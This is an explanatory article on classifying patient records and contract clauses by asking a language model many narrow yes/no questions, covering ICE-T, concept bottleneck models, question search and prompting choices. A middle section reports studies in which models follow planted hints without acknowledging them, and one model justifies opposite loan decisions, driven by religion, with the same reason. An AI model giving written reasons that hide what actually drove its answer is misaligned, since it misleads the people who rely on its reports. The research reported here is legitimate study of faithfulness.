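# Classifying medical and legal documents by asking a language model many narrow questions

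## Splitting one classification into many questions: the idea and its purpose

Document classification means assigning a document to one of a fixed set of categories. Much routine work in medicine and law takes this form. For example, a research nurse reads a patient's record and decides whether the patient meets a criterion for joining a clinical trial, and a consumer lawyer reads a clause in an online contract and decides whether it is unfair. Often the only categories are yes and no, even when the document is long.

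Large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce further text, can do this reading. The simplest way to use one is to put the document into a prompt and ask outright for the classification, for example, whether the patient has a major complication of diabetes. This prompt is a *direct question*, and the reply is hard to contest. A doctor who disagrees with a bare "yes" has no premise to dispute, because she cannot tell whether the model relied on a laboratory value, misread a note about the patient's mother, or reacted to the word "diabetes" alone. She can reread the whole record and reach her own verdict, but then the model has saved her no work, and she still cannot say where it went wrong. For her it is a *black-box model*, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output in terms they understand.

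The alternative is to split the decision into a fixed list of narrow questions, each about one criterion. The model answers the questions, and a separate rule that people can inspect turns the answers into a decision. The doctor can then see which answers the decision depends on and check them. A worked case shows most clearly how much of the decision this exposes.

### Four steps on one patient record

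*Interpretable Cross-Examination Technique (ICE-T)* (Muric, Delay and Minton, 2024) sets out the procedure in four steps. One of its test tasks comes from a 2018 research competition that supplied the records of 288 patients, with labels for 13 trial criteria, one of which is a major diabetes-related complication.

The first step is to write the questions. The *question set* for this criterion has five *sub-questions*. One covers the whole criterion by asking whether the patient has any major complication. The other four each cover one kind of damage: retinopathy (damage to the retina), poorly healing wounds or amputation, kidney damage, and neuropathy (nerve damage, felt as numbness, pain or tingling in the hands and feet). The same five sub-questions are used for every record.

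Next, the language model receives the record and the questions, and may answer each question only with yes, no or unknown. Suppose the answers for an invented patient are yes, no, unknown, yes, no.

The third step turns these words into numbers. Yes becomes 1, no becomes 0 and unknown becomes 0.5, so the patient's *answer vector* is (1, 0, 0.5, 1, 0).

The last part is the *combiner*, the rule or small statistical model that turns the answer vector into a decision. For this task, Muric and colleagues train theirs on 202 records whose correct label is known and hold back 86 for testing. They give three reasons for learning the rule from data instead of writing it by hand: people without expertise seldom know a good set of questions and rules, real records satisfy some criteria and fail others, and the possible combinations of answers soon become too numerous to list by hand. Five questions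 with three possible answers each allow 243 vectors, and ten allow 59,049.

Logistic regression is one of the easiest combiners to interpret. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weights below are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Sub-question | Answer | Number | Weight | Contribution |
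|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any major complication | yes | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Retinopathy | no | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wounds or amputation | unknown | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Kidney damage | yes | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Neuropathy | no | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

With a constant of −2.5, the total is 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82. If the cut-off is 0.5, the patient meets the criterion. If the doctor finds that the kidney answer is wrong, she can change only that answer to no and recalculate the result. The total falls to −0.5 and the probability to about 0.38, so the patient no longer meets the criterion.

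### The three links of a trace

A *trace* is the stored record of one such decision, consisting of the passages, the answers, the weights or rules, and the result. It links the text to the answers, the answers to the score, and the score to the decision.

A lookup table converts each answer to a score, and anyone can check it at a glance. People may well object to treating "unknown" as halfway between yes and no, but that choice is in plain view. The step from scores to decision is only as readable as the combiner. Muric and colleagues concede in a footnote that interpretability varies with the classifier chosen, and some of those they tried are hard to interpret, such as random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees. This is less of a problem with so few questions, because an auditor can run the combiner on all 243 possible vectors and print every decision it could make, although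 the printout would not justify those decisions.

The language model still reads the record, and nobody can follow how it gets from those pages to "yes" on kidney damage. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) describes the same arrangement in related systems, where a black box extracts a few facts that people understand and a fully transparent model does the rest. Splitting the classification makes the unexplained part smaller. A clinician can check a "yes" on kidney damage by looking for a diagnosis of nephropathy, without knowing how the model reached its answer.

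That is a real gain, but two features of the example limit it. First, the sub-question about any major complication nearly repeats the direct question, so if the combiner relies mostly on that answer, the trace gives the doctor little more information than the verdict alone. Second, an answer can contain information about the final label that goes beyond its sub-question, a problem known as leakage.

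### Explaining the answer afterwards

One could also keep the direct question and try to explain the model's answer afterwards. Attribution methods do this by scoring each part of the input by how much it changed the output. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour on inputs similar to a single case. SHAP, also widely used, draws on cooperative game theory to divide the prediction among the input features, based on how the output changes as features are added in different orders.

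This takes many runs of the model. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, applied SHAP to three small open language models that estimated, from 21 fields per application, whether a borrower would repay a loan. Even with only four random orderings of the fields, each loan took about 440 model calls. The diabetes question set takes five calls if each question has its own prompt. According to the explanation generated by one of the models, Google's Gemma-2-9B, a high ratio of debt to income lowers the chance of repayment, but its SHAP values showed high ratios raising the predicted chance. AlMarri and colleagues treat SHAP as the standard and take the mismatch as evidence against the model's explanation. With so few orderings, though, the SHAP values are also rough estimates, and a loan officer given both would have trouble knowing which to believe.

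*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that attribution scores show which features had influence but not what association the model had learned. A doctor who saw an accurate, high score for the word "creatinine" (a blood marker of kidney function) would know that the word mattered, but not whether the model had treated the patient's level as high.

### The model's own written reasons

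The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. Models readily write out reasons, and the reasons usually read well. When a decision is contested, though, their *faithfulness* matters most. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers test faithfulness by changing the input and seeing what happens to the answer and the reasons.

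Afolabi and colleagues did this with 100 medical exam questions and three commercial models from 2025, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each tied to a phrase quoted from the question. The researchers then blacked out the quoted phrases one at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. That figure alone is limited evidence that the steps had little influence, because an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model can lose one and still reach it. The researchers call the figure a lower bound on the influence of the steps.

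In their other main test, whose results are harder to explain away, they added a line to the prompt stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Two of the three almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and the third, Claude, did so about half the time. The sample is small and an explicit hint is crude, but a patient record may well contain something similar, such as an earlier doctor's mistaken diagnosis. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes the removal test as the closest existing partial solution for checking faithfulness in clinical reasoning, which suggests that the medical evidence is still thin.

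Studies outside medicine have used larger samples, and the rates they report vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) planted six kinds of hint in 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, the worst model acknowledged it in the working in 39.7% of cases and the best in 89.9%. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which Young set out to extend, had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* also found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the workings but in only about 28.6% of the final answer texts, which are usually all a doctor or judge would see.

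This can happen without anything being planted. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied yes-or-no decisions on job applications, loans and university admissions, the closest task in these studies to document classification. They altered one attribute of an application at a time and looked for attributes that shifted the decision but were seldom mentioned in the written reasoning. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, once as an insurmountable concern and once as outweighed by good credit. Either explanation would look sound to someone who had not seen the other. Over 2,500 applications, the effect was small, at 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions, and most decisions did not depend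 on it.

Some researchers think this picture too bleak. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had other language models make such predictions, with and without the explanation, on 7,000 pairs of cases that included heart disease and diabetes. They then measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

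(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Across 18 models the result was 11% to 37%, so the reasons do carry information about how a model decides. In the same experiment, though, 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong.

Researchers also disagree about the tests. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies two other tests to reasoning that fails the hint test, and a sizeable share passes, though the share varies greatly by model. A model's failure to mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that the rest of its reasoning played no part in its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further, arguing that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations at all.

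Explanations that are informative on average are useful to someone studying models in bulk. But a patient refused a place in a trial has only one decision and one explanation, and she can't tell whether that explanation is misleading. This seems to be the better argument for a question set, and it holds even if written explanations have some value.

Hidden influences can still affect the answers to sub-questions. A misleading remark in the record can bias the answer on kidney damage just as it can bias a direct verdict. But the combiner sees only the five numbers, so an influence can change the decision only by changing at least one answer, and a person can check each answer against the record. There is also some evidence that splitting helps the reasoning. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, whose work Young cites, found that written reasoning was more faithful when the model broke a question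 into sub-questions before answering.

### Models that are readable from the start

The case for building the explanation into the model predates current language models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation added afterwards cannot be fully faithful, because one that always matched the black box would be the same model and make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are. An explanation can also predict well for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies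 that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so such a model could reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never used race.

She recommends using models that people can read in the first place. She calls it a myth that such models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. She says a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

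Rudin's argument is limited to structured data, and a patient record is mostly prose, with no column for "kidney damage". Once the question set supplies the columns, her argument applies to the combiner, but not to the language model that fills them in. By her standard, then, the system as a whole is only partly interpretable. Rudin also remarks that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries on a form with 130 factors, more than half of the forms will contain an error. The same arithmetic is a reason to avoid long question sets. If a language model gets each answer wrong 5% of the time, independently, 23% of traces with five questions will contain at least one false answer, as will 64% of traces with twenty.

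*Concept bottleneck models* fill in the columns by machine. They first predict a set of named concepts, then predict the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), though they trace the idea to 2009 systems for recognising faces and animals. They used ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to predict the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that one value, and the model then recalculates the severity.

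The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where the best version had a slightly lower error than a standard network (0.418 against 0.441). On photographs of birds it reduced accuracy slightly, with 19.9% of species wrong against 17.5% for the standard network. Feng and colleagues, however, regard a significant loss of accuracy as the persistent weakness of the approach. They have a language model answer the concept questions and pass the answers to a logistic regression, much as in the diabetes example.

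Muric and colleagues developed ICE-T at InferLink, a Los Angeles company, for a consulting client that needed to classify biomedical texts. The project required a method that performed as well as a human expert, gave interpretable results, and helped find mislabelled data. Conventional black-box models and direct prompting had both fallen short. The original task remains confidential, but the team later tested ICE-T on public data and reported higher average scores than with direct questions. They also named medicine and law as fields where it should be useful.

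ICE-T has the same basic design as a concept bottleneck model, but its training doesn't require anyone to check the intermediate answers. Koh and colleagues had a human label for every concept in their training data, so they could measure how often the model was right about bone spurs, for example. They warn that correcting concepts is of little use if the model predicts them badly. Muric and colleagues train only on the final label. Their combiner can learn whether a "yes" on kidney damage helps predict that label without anyone checking whether the patient's kidneys are damaged.

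## Choosing a suitable decision and writing the questions

A "yes" to a question about kidney damage means different things in different decisions. In the trial-screening task, kidney damage is part of the definition of a major diabetes complication, so a correct "yes" nearly decides the answer. When a hospital predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, kidney damage only changes the probability. When a surgeon decides whether a patient is too frail for an operation, it is one of many things she may weigh, perhaps without being able to say how. These differences affect where the questions can come from and how much the finished trace can explain.

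### Criteria, predictions and overall judgements

Some decisions apply criteria that are already written down, such as the trial criteria in the 2018 n2c2 competition. One of these is almost mechanical, since a patient meets it if the record contains a value between 6.5% and 9.5% for HbA1c, a blood marker of average sugar levels. Others list several conditions and state how many a patient must satisfy. Questions for such a decision can restate the definition, with one sub-question for each element, and anyone can check whether they do by comparing the two.

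Written criteria still leave gaps. The n2c2 records contain notes from several visits, and a patient's creatinine may be high in one note and normal in the next. *A rule-based approach to identify patient eligibility criteria for clinical trials* (Karystianis, Florez-Vargas and colleagues, 2019) treated one high value anywhere in the record as enough. *Cohort Selection for Clinical Trials From Longitudinal Patient Records* (Spasic, Krzeminski and colleagues, 2019) found no clear guideline on conflicting values and used a learning algorithm to infer a policy from the labelled records. Anyone who writes the question "Is the patient's creatinine above normal?" faces the same choice and should state in the question how to treat conflicting values.

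The default answer to each question, used when the record has no relevant evidence, also matters. The competition's rules assume that a patient speaks English and makes her own medical decisions unless the record indicates otherwise, while the other eleven criteria count as not met until evidence appears.

Predictions aren't based on any such text. Feng and colleagues give the example of hospital readmission, where the list of contributing factors has no natural end. Even "smoking status" splits into whether the patient has quit, whether she uses other substances, and so on. Past records can show that the answers to a set of questions helped predict readmission, but not that the listed factors cause it or that the list is complete. Two quite different sets may predict equally well.

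In the remaining cases the label is somebody's overall judgement. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) describes an instructor who draws up a rubric after reading a few essays, then discovers halfway through the pile that grammar matters too and has to go back to the first essays. People also disagree in such judgements. *Deep Natural Language Feature Learning for Interpretable Prediction* (Urrutia, Buc and Barriere, 2023) uses scientific abstracts that two annotators had judged relevant or irrelevant to a literature review, and a third annotator had to settle 14% of the cases.

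Here a question set can describe only what tends to accompany the judges' verdicts, not their reasons. A school could adopt the list as its official rubric and require its graders to follow it, which would make grading a decision based on written criteria. That may well be an improvement, but it is a change of policy, and the school should not present it as an account of how its graders decided before. Many legal decisions combine written criteria with judgment, since a rule may list definite elements but leave one of them to a judge's sense of what is fair.

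### Asking an expert

Someone who knows the field is the obvious person to write the questions. Muric and colleagues report, without giving figures, that expert-written questions generally performed better in their own small trials than questions written by a language model. They still used only model-written questions in the published ICE-T experiments, because these are easy to reproduce, limit human bias, and show what the method can do when no expert is available.

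Putting expert knowledge into a classifier used to take a lot of work. Karystianis and colleagues spent about three weeks writing 14 dictionaries and 288 text-matching rules for the n2c2 task, and Spasic and colleagues spent just under two person-months on their system. Most of that work went into anticipating how doctors phrase things, and a language model makes much of it unnecessary. The questions still need to rest on sound assumptions about the subject. Karystianis and colleagues assumed that patients with dementia could not make their own medical decisions, which caused two errors in the 86 test records. The sub-question "Does the patient have dementia?" would be easy to answer, but using it to decide whether patients can make their own medical decisions would repeat the mistake.

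The case for experts is weaker for predictions. Feng and colleagues used photographs of birds to compare the concepts their automatic search had found with concepts that people had chosen and annotated. The automatic concepts gave an accuracy of 68.0% and the human ones 65.8%. The confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, and the comparison mixes the choice of concepts with the quality of the annotations, so neither source was clearly better.

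### Asking a language model once

To get the questions for ICE-T, Muric and colleagues used a one-line prompt that gave GPT-4 the direct question, which they call the primary question, and requested a certain number of yes/no questions that would help answer it. They requested four each time and used all four unedited. The direct question itself became the fifth sub-question.

This takes one call per task, but GPT-4 wrote the questions without a sample record, labelled cases or the official guidelines. Its only information about the criterion was the part repeated in the direct question, so any mistake there could carry over to the other four questions.

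In an earlier method, Urrutia and colleagues showed ChatGPT 21 randomly chosen training texts and had it write five basic yes/no questions for each text that would help with the main task. They then grouped similar questions by hand and reworded each group as one general question with a verifiable answer. This produced 13 *binary subtask questions* for the abstracts and 10 for a second task, spotting incoherent answers by fourth-grade pupils to open mathematics questions.

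ChatGPT answered these questions for a tenth of the training texts, and the researchers used its answers to train BERT, a much smaller language model, to answer yes/no questions about a text. BERT could also handle questions that were not in its training data, so the researchers enlarged the sets to 109 and 66 questions with paraphrases and additions of their own. An automatic step then selected the useful questions for a decision tree, which people can read as a chain of yes/no branches.

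Adding the questions to hand-made linguistic features improved the scores, but the questions alone did worse than the features alone. On the pupils' answers, a tree that used only the questions had an F1 score of 56% (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases that get flagged). A tree that used only the features reached 74%, and one that used both reached 78%. For the abstracts, the corresponding scores were 62%, 65% and 68%, and a BERT model that read the text directly also reached 68%. These are 2023 models, and a current one would probably answer the questions better. The procedure of drawing questions from real documents and having a person merge the duplicates is the more durable contribution.

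### Searching for questions with labelled data

When nobody knows the right questions in advance, labelled documents can help find them. Feng and colleagues' method, BC-LLM, tries a set of questions, identifies what the set fails to explain, and replaces the questions one at a time.

The method first has a language model list short phrases for every document, such as "chronic kidney disease". A logistic regression finds the phrases that best predict the label, and the language model turns these into an initial set of questions, which is then updated. The experiments started with between four and ten questions.

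1. The program drops one question from the set and splits the labelled documents at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, it fits a model that predicts the label from the answers to the remaining questions and from the phrases. Phrases with large weights point to information that the remaining questions miss.
3. The language model receives a list of these phrases and proposes about ten replacement questions, each with a probability that it is the right one. From "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury" it might propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
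4. The language model answers the proposed questions for every document, taking all ten in one call.
5. The program compares a proposed question with the dropped one on the second half of the documents, and accepts or rejects it.

The program then moves to the next question in the set. In the experiments it went through the whole set about five times.

For a single proposed question, the probability of acceptance is

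α = min{1, p(y_rest | y_S, c_new, X) / p(y_rest | y_S, c_old, X)}

X stands for the texts, y_S for the labels in the first half and y_rest for those in the second. The old question set is c_old, and c_new is the same set with one question replaced. Each p is the probability that a logistic regression gives to the true labels of the second half after learning from the first, averaged over the plausible weights. The program divides the new set's probability by the old set's, caps the result at 1, and uses it as the chance of accepting the new set. It therefore always accepts a set that makes the labels twice as probable, and accepts one that makes them a fifth as probable one time in five. Accepting a worse set now and then keeps the search from settling too early.

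The split into halves is the clever part. The general rule for searches of this type, called Metropolis–Hastings, also takes into account how likely each question was to be proposed:

[p(c_new | all labels) × Q(c_old)] / [p(c_old | all labels) × Q(c_new)]

Q is the probability that the language model proposes a question c. If the model proposes questions without seeing any data, the search is valid but slow, since most proposals are irrelevant and get rejected. If the model sees the whole dataset and Q already reflects all the labels, Q equals p(c | all labels) and the ratio is always 1. The program would then accept every proposal, whatever the data showed. If the model sees only half the data, Q stands for p(c | y_S), where y_S is the labels in that half. Since p(c | all labels) is proportional to p(y_rest | y_S, c) × p(c | y_S), Q cancels and only the question's fit to the other half remains.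 A batch of ten proposals requires a longer formula. The program draws one proposal in proportion to its fit and its stated probability, then compares the total for the batch with the total after the old question replaces the drawn one.

The output is a collection of question sets. In the experiments, the program kept the last 20 and averaged their predictions. A question that appears in most of them has strong support. However, averaging makes decisions harder to trace, because a doctor who wants to check one may have to read several overlapping question sets, each with its own weights. A hospital could use only one set, but it would then lose the averaging that the method relies on to estimate uncertainty.

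### What the convergence theorem covers

Feng and colleagues also prove that the search converges. For a question set c, let L(c) be the average log-probability of the true label when the logistic regression uses the best possible weights for c. As the number of labelled documents grows without limit, the long-run share of time that the search spends on the set with the highest L approaches 1. This holds even if the language model's stated probabilities are poor or contradict each other, which is a strength because such flaws are likely.

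The conditions are demanding, though. The documents must be independent draws from one source. There must be a single best set of questions, ignoring their order, and it must beat every other set by a fixed margin. Whenever the right question is missing, the language model must have at least some minimum probability of proposing it, because more data can't make up for a question the model never proposes.

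The theorem's condition that there be a single best set of questions is hard to meet when some questions are near-synonyms. "Does the patient smoke?" and "Has the patient ever smoked?" can have nearly identical answers in a given hospital, so neither predicts the label much better than the other. The theorem also does not cover a search that stops after five passes on a thousand records, which is how people will use it. The best set is the one that best predicts the label from the language model's own answers, so if the model regularly misreads "former smoker" as "smoker", the search may select the smoking question because of that error. The proof does not show that the chosen questions are causal, fair or acceptable to a clinician.

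Feng and colleagues tested the search in a simulation with realistic amounts of data. They took real patient notes from MIMIC-IV, a public hospital database, and generated an artificial label from five known questions about alcohol, smoking, recreational drugs, unemployment and retirement. They did not tell the language model what the label meant. With 400 notes, the search predicted the label about as well as a model given the five true questions from the start. Even with 800 notes, the final sets of questions contained several variants of the smoking question that could hardly be distinguished using the data.

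This is good evidence that the search can work under favourable conditions. The researchers had generated the label with a logistic regression, the same kind of model that the search fits. They also counted a question as found if its answers had a correlation above 0.5 with those of a true one, so a related question could pass. That may be good enough for prediction, but in a trace that a patient will read, "has smoked" and "smokes" are different statements about her. Accuracy was much lower in the harder trial, which used real readmissions at a hospital.

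### Comparing documents in pairs

BC-LLM needs a label for every document. Arnaudo and colleagues propose finding candidate features without labels by asking a language model how two documents differ. Given two cover letters, the model might write that the first shows more experience and the second better knowledge of security. Another model call groups such remarks from many pairs into a shared list of features. For each pair, a feature then has the value 1 if the first letter was stronger on it, −1 if the second was, and 0 if the model did not mention it.

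A statistical model turns these records into a score for every letter on every feature. Let Δ be the difference between two letters' scores on a feature, and let σ be the function with which logistic regression turns a total into a probability. Then

- the probability that the language model mentions the feature is σ(f(Δ) + γ), where f(Δ) = log(2 cosh Δ) grows with the size of the difference in either direction, and γ is the model's general readiness to mention that feature;
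- if it mentions the feature, the probability that it names the first letter as stronger is σ(Δ + β), where β is its bias towards whichever letter comes first.

Silence therefore counts as evidence that two letters are similar on a feature. The statistics also show which features have scores too unreliable to keep.

The researchers tested this on 200 synthetic cover letters for a real security engineering job at Google, in which they had planted known features. Their method recovered all the features it was supposed to find. Language models that listed the features directly, from either the whole collection or samples of it, missed some and merged others. But the planted features were almost uncorrelated by design. Among real applicants, years of experience and a prestigious employer often go together, so they would be harder to separate. On real debates from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum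 where people try to change each other's minds, the method found several features associated with persuasion and predicted success about as well as established methods.

The approach suits overall judgements best, as it resembles the essay instructor's side-by-side comparison of two essays. The comparisons show the differences a language model reports, but a human judge may care about something else, so the features still need testing against human verdicts. The output is also a score on a scale, so to use such a feature as a sub-question, someone has to turn "shows more experience" into a yes-or-no question, for instance by choosing a number of years.

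### Tests for a single question

A person can check each question before it is used, wherever it came from. The prompt Feng and colleagues use to request new questions contains several useful rules.

A question should concern one fact. A question that combines stomach pain with being female is a bad one, because a "yes" would not establish either fact. A question should also have a clear yes and a clear no. "Does the note mention the patient having difficulty?" fails, because the difficulty could be financial or physical. A question with the same answer for almost everybody, such as whether a patient in hospital is sick, carries little information. A new question should not repeat an old one in other words, as "high blood pressure" repeats "hypertension". The prompt rules out candidate questions expected to agree or disagree with an existing question more than 95% of the time.

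Another test is whether the question can be answered from the document. Most of the questions in BC-LLM pass because they take the form "Does the note mention...?", which can always be answered from the text. But a "no" then covers both patients who do not smoke and patients whose doctors wrote nothing about smoking. ICE-T's questions are mostly about the patient, and its "unknown" answer can distinguish the two cases.

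People can measure repetition and lack of variety by running the questions on a sample and counting the answers. But they should apply the rule on variety with care when the decision rests on written criteria. Only 3 of the 86 n2c2 test records met the drug abuse criterion, so a question about drug abuse will get "no" nearly every time, but it is still essential. The rule makes most sense for predictions, where a question is only worth asking if it is informative.

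### ICE-T's questions under these tests

Muric and colleagues published all their questions, so readers can check them, and many are fine. For the criterion on abdominal surgery, the direct question lists surgery inside the abdomen, removal of part of the intestine, and obstruction of the small bowel, and three of the sub-questions cover these one at a time. For the criterion on recent heart attacks, the direct question uses the six months before the date of the latest record, as the criterion requires.

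Others can't be answered from the document. One is whether all the patient's HbA1c results have been recorded and updated, but a record doesn't show which results are missing from it. All four of the added questions on dietary supplements address the patient as "you", although the model is the one answering. GPT-4 would probably interpret them correctly, but the wording is suited to an interview rather than to reading a file. These questions also cover the past two months without giving a date to count back from, and the records are years old. The last question on abdominal surgery refers to operations not "mentioned above", which makes no sense if the model receives each question separately.

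The contract task has a similar problem. Its documents are single sentences from online platforms' terms of service, and one sub-question is whether the consumer had an opportunity to negotiate the terms. A single sentence will almost never reveal that. A model may answer "unknown" every time, or "no" every time because its training data indicates that consumers don't negotiate terms with platforms like YouTube. Either way, the answer does not help to separate fair sentences from unfair ones.

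Several questions cover more than one fact. The diabetes question on retinopathy also accepts any significant change in vision, so a patient who needs new glasses could get a "yes". Another diabetes question covers skin conditions, slow-healing wounds and amputations, and does not require that diabetes caused them. For the criterion on speaking English, one question is whether the record indicates a language preference, and the answer is "yes" whether the patient prefers English or Spanish.

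One of the added questions also repeats the direct question on HbA1c, as both ask whether a result lies between 6.5 and 9.5. The other three are about record-keeping.

None of this necessarily lowers accuracy. The combiner can learn to ignore a useless answer, and asking the same thing twice may even reduce the effect of an occasional mistake. But it makes the trace less useful, because a doctor may read five answers and learn something from only one. Muric and colleagues name poorly formulated questions as a limitation of the method.

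### The coronary disease criterion

The most serious case is advanced coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the vessels that supply the heart. Under the n2c2 definition, as Karystianis and colleagues report it, a patient meets the criterion if at least two of four conditions hold. The table compares these conditions with ICE-T's five sub-questions and adds wording that would cover what the sub-questions leave out.

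| Condition in the definition | ICE-T's sub-questions | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Takes two or more medicines for coronary artery disease | All five: two or more medicines; any treatment; any medicine; more than one medicine; medicines taken at the same time | Does the latest note list two or more medicines for coronary artery disease? |
| Has had a heart attack | None | Does the record state that the patient has ever had a heart attack? |
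| Currently has angina (chest pain from the heart) | None | Does the latest note report current angina? |
| Has or has had ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | None | Does the record report ischaemia of the heart at any time? |

The error starts with the direct question, which is whether the patient currently takes two or more medicines for the disease. Someone had mistaken the first condition of the criterion for the whole criterion, and GPT-4, as instructed, wrote four more questions about treatment. Consistent answers to the five questions can form only four patterns: no treatment, treatment without medicines, one medicine, or several. None of the questions covers heart attacks or angina, so the answers can't show that a patient who takes one medicine, has had a heart attack and now has angina meets the official criterion. The answers are also all "yes" for a patient who takes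 two medicines but fails the criterion because none of the other conditions is met.

Even so, the set did well in testing. With GPT-4's answers, ICE-T reached an F1 score of 91%, averaged over the patients who met the criterion and those who did not. On the same 86 records, Spasic and colleagues' system scored 88%. The rules of Karystianis and colleagues covered all four conditions but scored only 72%. Listing the right conditions therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the system still has to find each condition in the text, and GPT-4 does this far better than a dictionary from 2019. The medication questions probably worked because patients on several heart medicines tend to have the other conditions too. GPT-4 may also have answered "yes" more readily when the whole record suggested severe disease.

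For a researcher who needs a list of likely candidates, 91% may be enough. But if a patient contested her exclusion from a trial, the trace would contain information about her prescriptions and nothing about her heart attack. It would show what the combiner used, but not that anyone had applied the criterion.

The wording in the last column still needs work. A heart attack is a result of ischaemia, so a single heart attack could meet two of the four conditions and be enough to qualify a patient. Whoever writes the questions has to find out whether the trial's doctors intend that, and word the fourth question accordingly.

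## Getting an answer to each question from the record

Once a hospital has settled its questions, it has to decide how to put them to the model. It can send them one at a time or all together, with the whole record or parts of it. It also has to choose which answers to accept and what evidence to require for them. These choices affect how often the answers are right and how much work it takes a doctor to check one.

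### One prompt or several

Separate prompting sends the model each question in its own call, together with the record. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test 46 models on 380 notes and 29 medical conditions, which took 11,020 prompts per model. *Ask, Don’t Judge*, a method for scoring machine-written text, also has a model answer each narrow yes/no question independently.

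Joint prompting puts the whole list of questions in one call. Feng and colleagues' search for questions uses it in batches of ten. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a system that collects facts from web pages about which health organisations use which software, and each of the system's checking calls covers nine yes/no criteria.

Joint prompting takes less computation because the model reads the record once instead of once per question. It may also prevent contradictions, such as "no" to taking any heart medicine and "yes" to taking two. But answers can also agree because each one becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next, so a "yes" on kidney damage can influence the answer on nerve damage. This is one possible cause of a halo effect, in which an overall impression of the case affects the separate answers.

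With separate prompts, a garbled reply also spoils only one answer instead of the whole set, and someone who rewords one question doesn't have to retest the others. Separate prompts also prevent the order of the questions from affecting the answers, which could happen in a joint prompt. There seem to be no published measurements of this effect on patient records, but a hospital can test for it by shuffling the questions in a joint prompt and counting the answers that change. Separate prompts seem safer for decisions that a patient may contest.

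### Yes, no and unknown

If the model can answer only yes or no, a "no" on past heart attacks can mean that a doctor ruled them out or, as with the smoking questions, that nobody wrote anything about them. In the second case, the patient may well have been treated for one at another hospital. A patient who contests the decision would want to know which it was, because she can fill a gap in the record by answering a question.

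Each question needs a default answer for when the record doesn't mention the matter, because the decision must still be yes or no. The n2c2 rules treat a patient with no recorded HbA1c value like one whose value is too low, as Spasic and colleagues explain, but they assume that she speaks English and makes her own decisions. This reflects what doctors write down, since few would note that a patient speaks English but many would note that she needed an interpreter.

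It seems best to keep the default for missing information out of the prompt. The model can then answer "unknown", and a visible table can convert that answer to 1 for speaking English and 0 for drug abuse. ICE-T instead converts every "unknown" to 0.5, so the combiner has to learn any such defaults from the labelled records.

"Unknown" can mean different things. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) used it for information that was either absent or inconclusive, so a record that didn't mention the subject received the same label as one that contradicted itself. A system can also report that information is missing when its search failed to find it. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) checks spoken claims about law and medicine against reference texts, and can answer that the texts do not cover a claim. In its test, it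 gave that answer for all 16 claims that the texts did not cover, but also for 23 that they did. In 13 of those 23 cases, the search had failed to retrieve the right passage.

Models also rarely answer "unknown" when given the option. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, put questions from an American registry of heart procedures to two Claude models and told them to decline when they were not confident. The models declined 1% of the time, and 4.9% of the time on questions about the timing of events, where their average accuracy was 62%. A low rate of "unknown" is therefore weak evidence that the records were clear.

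### A word or a probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, use these probabilities to grade an answer:

p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

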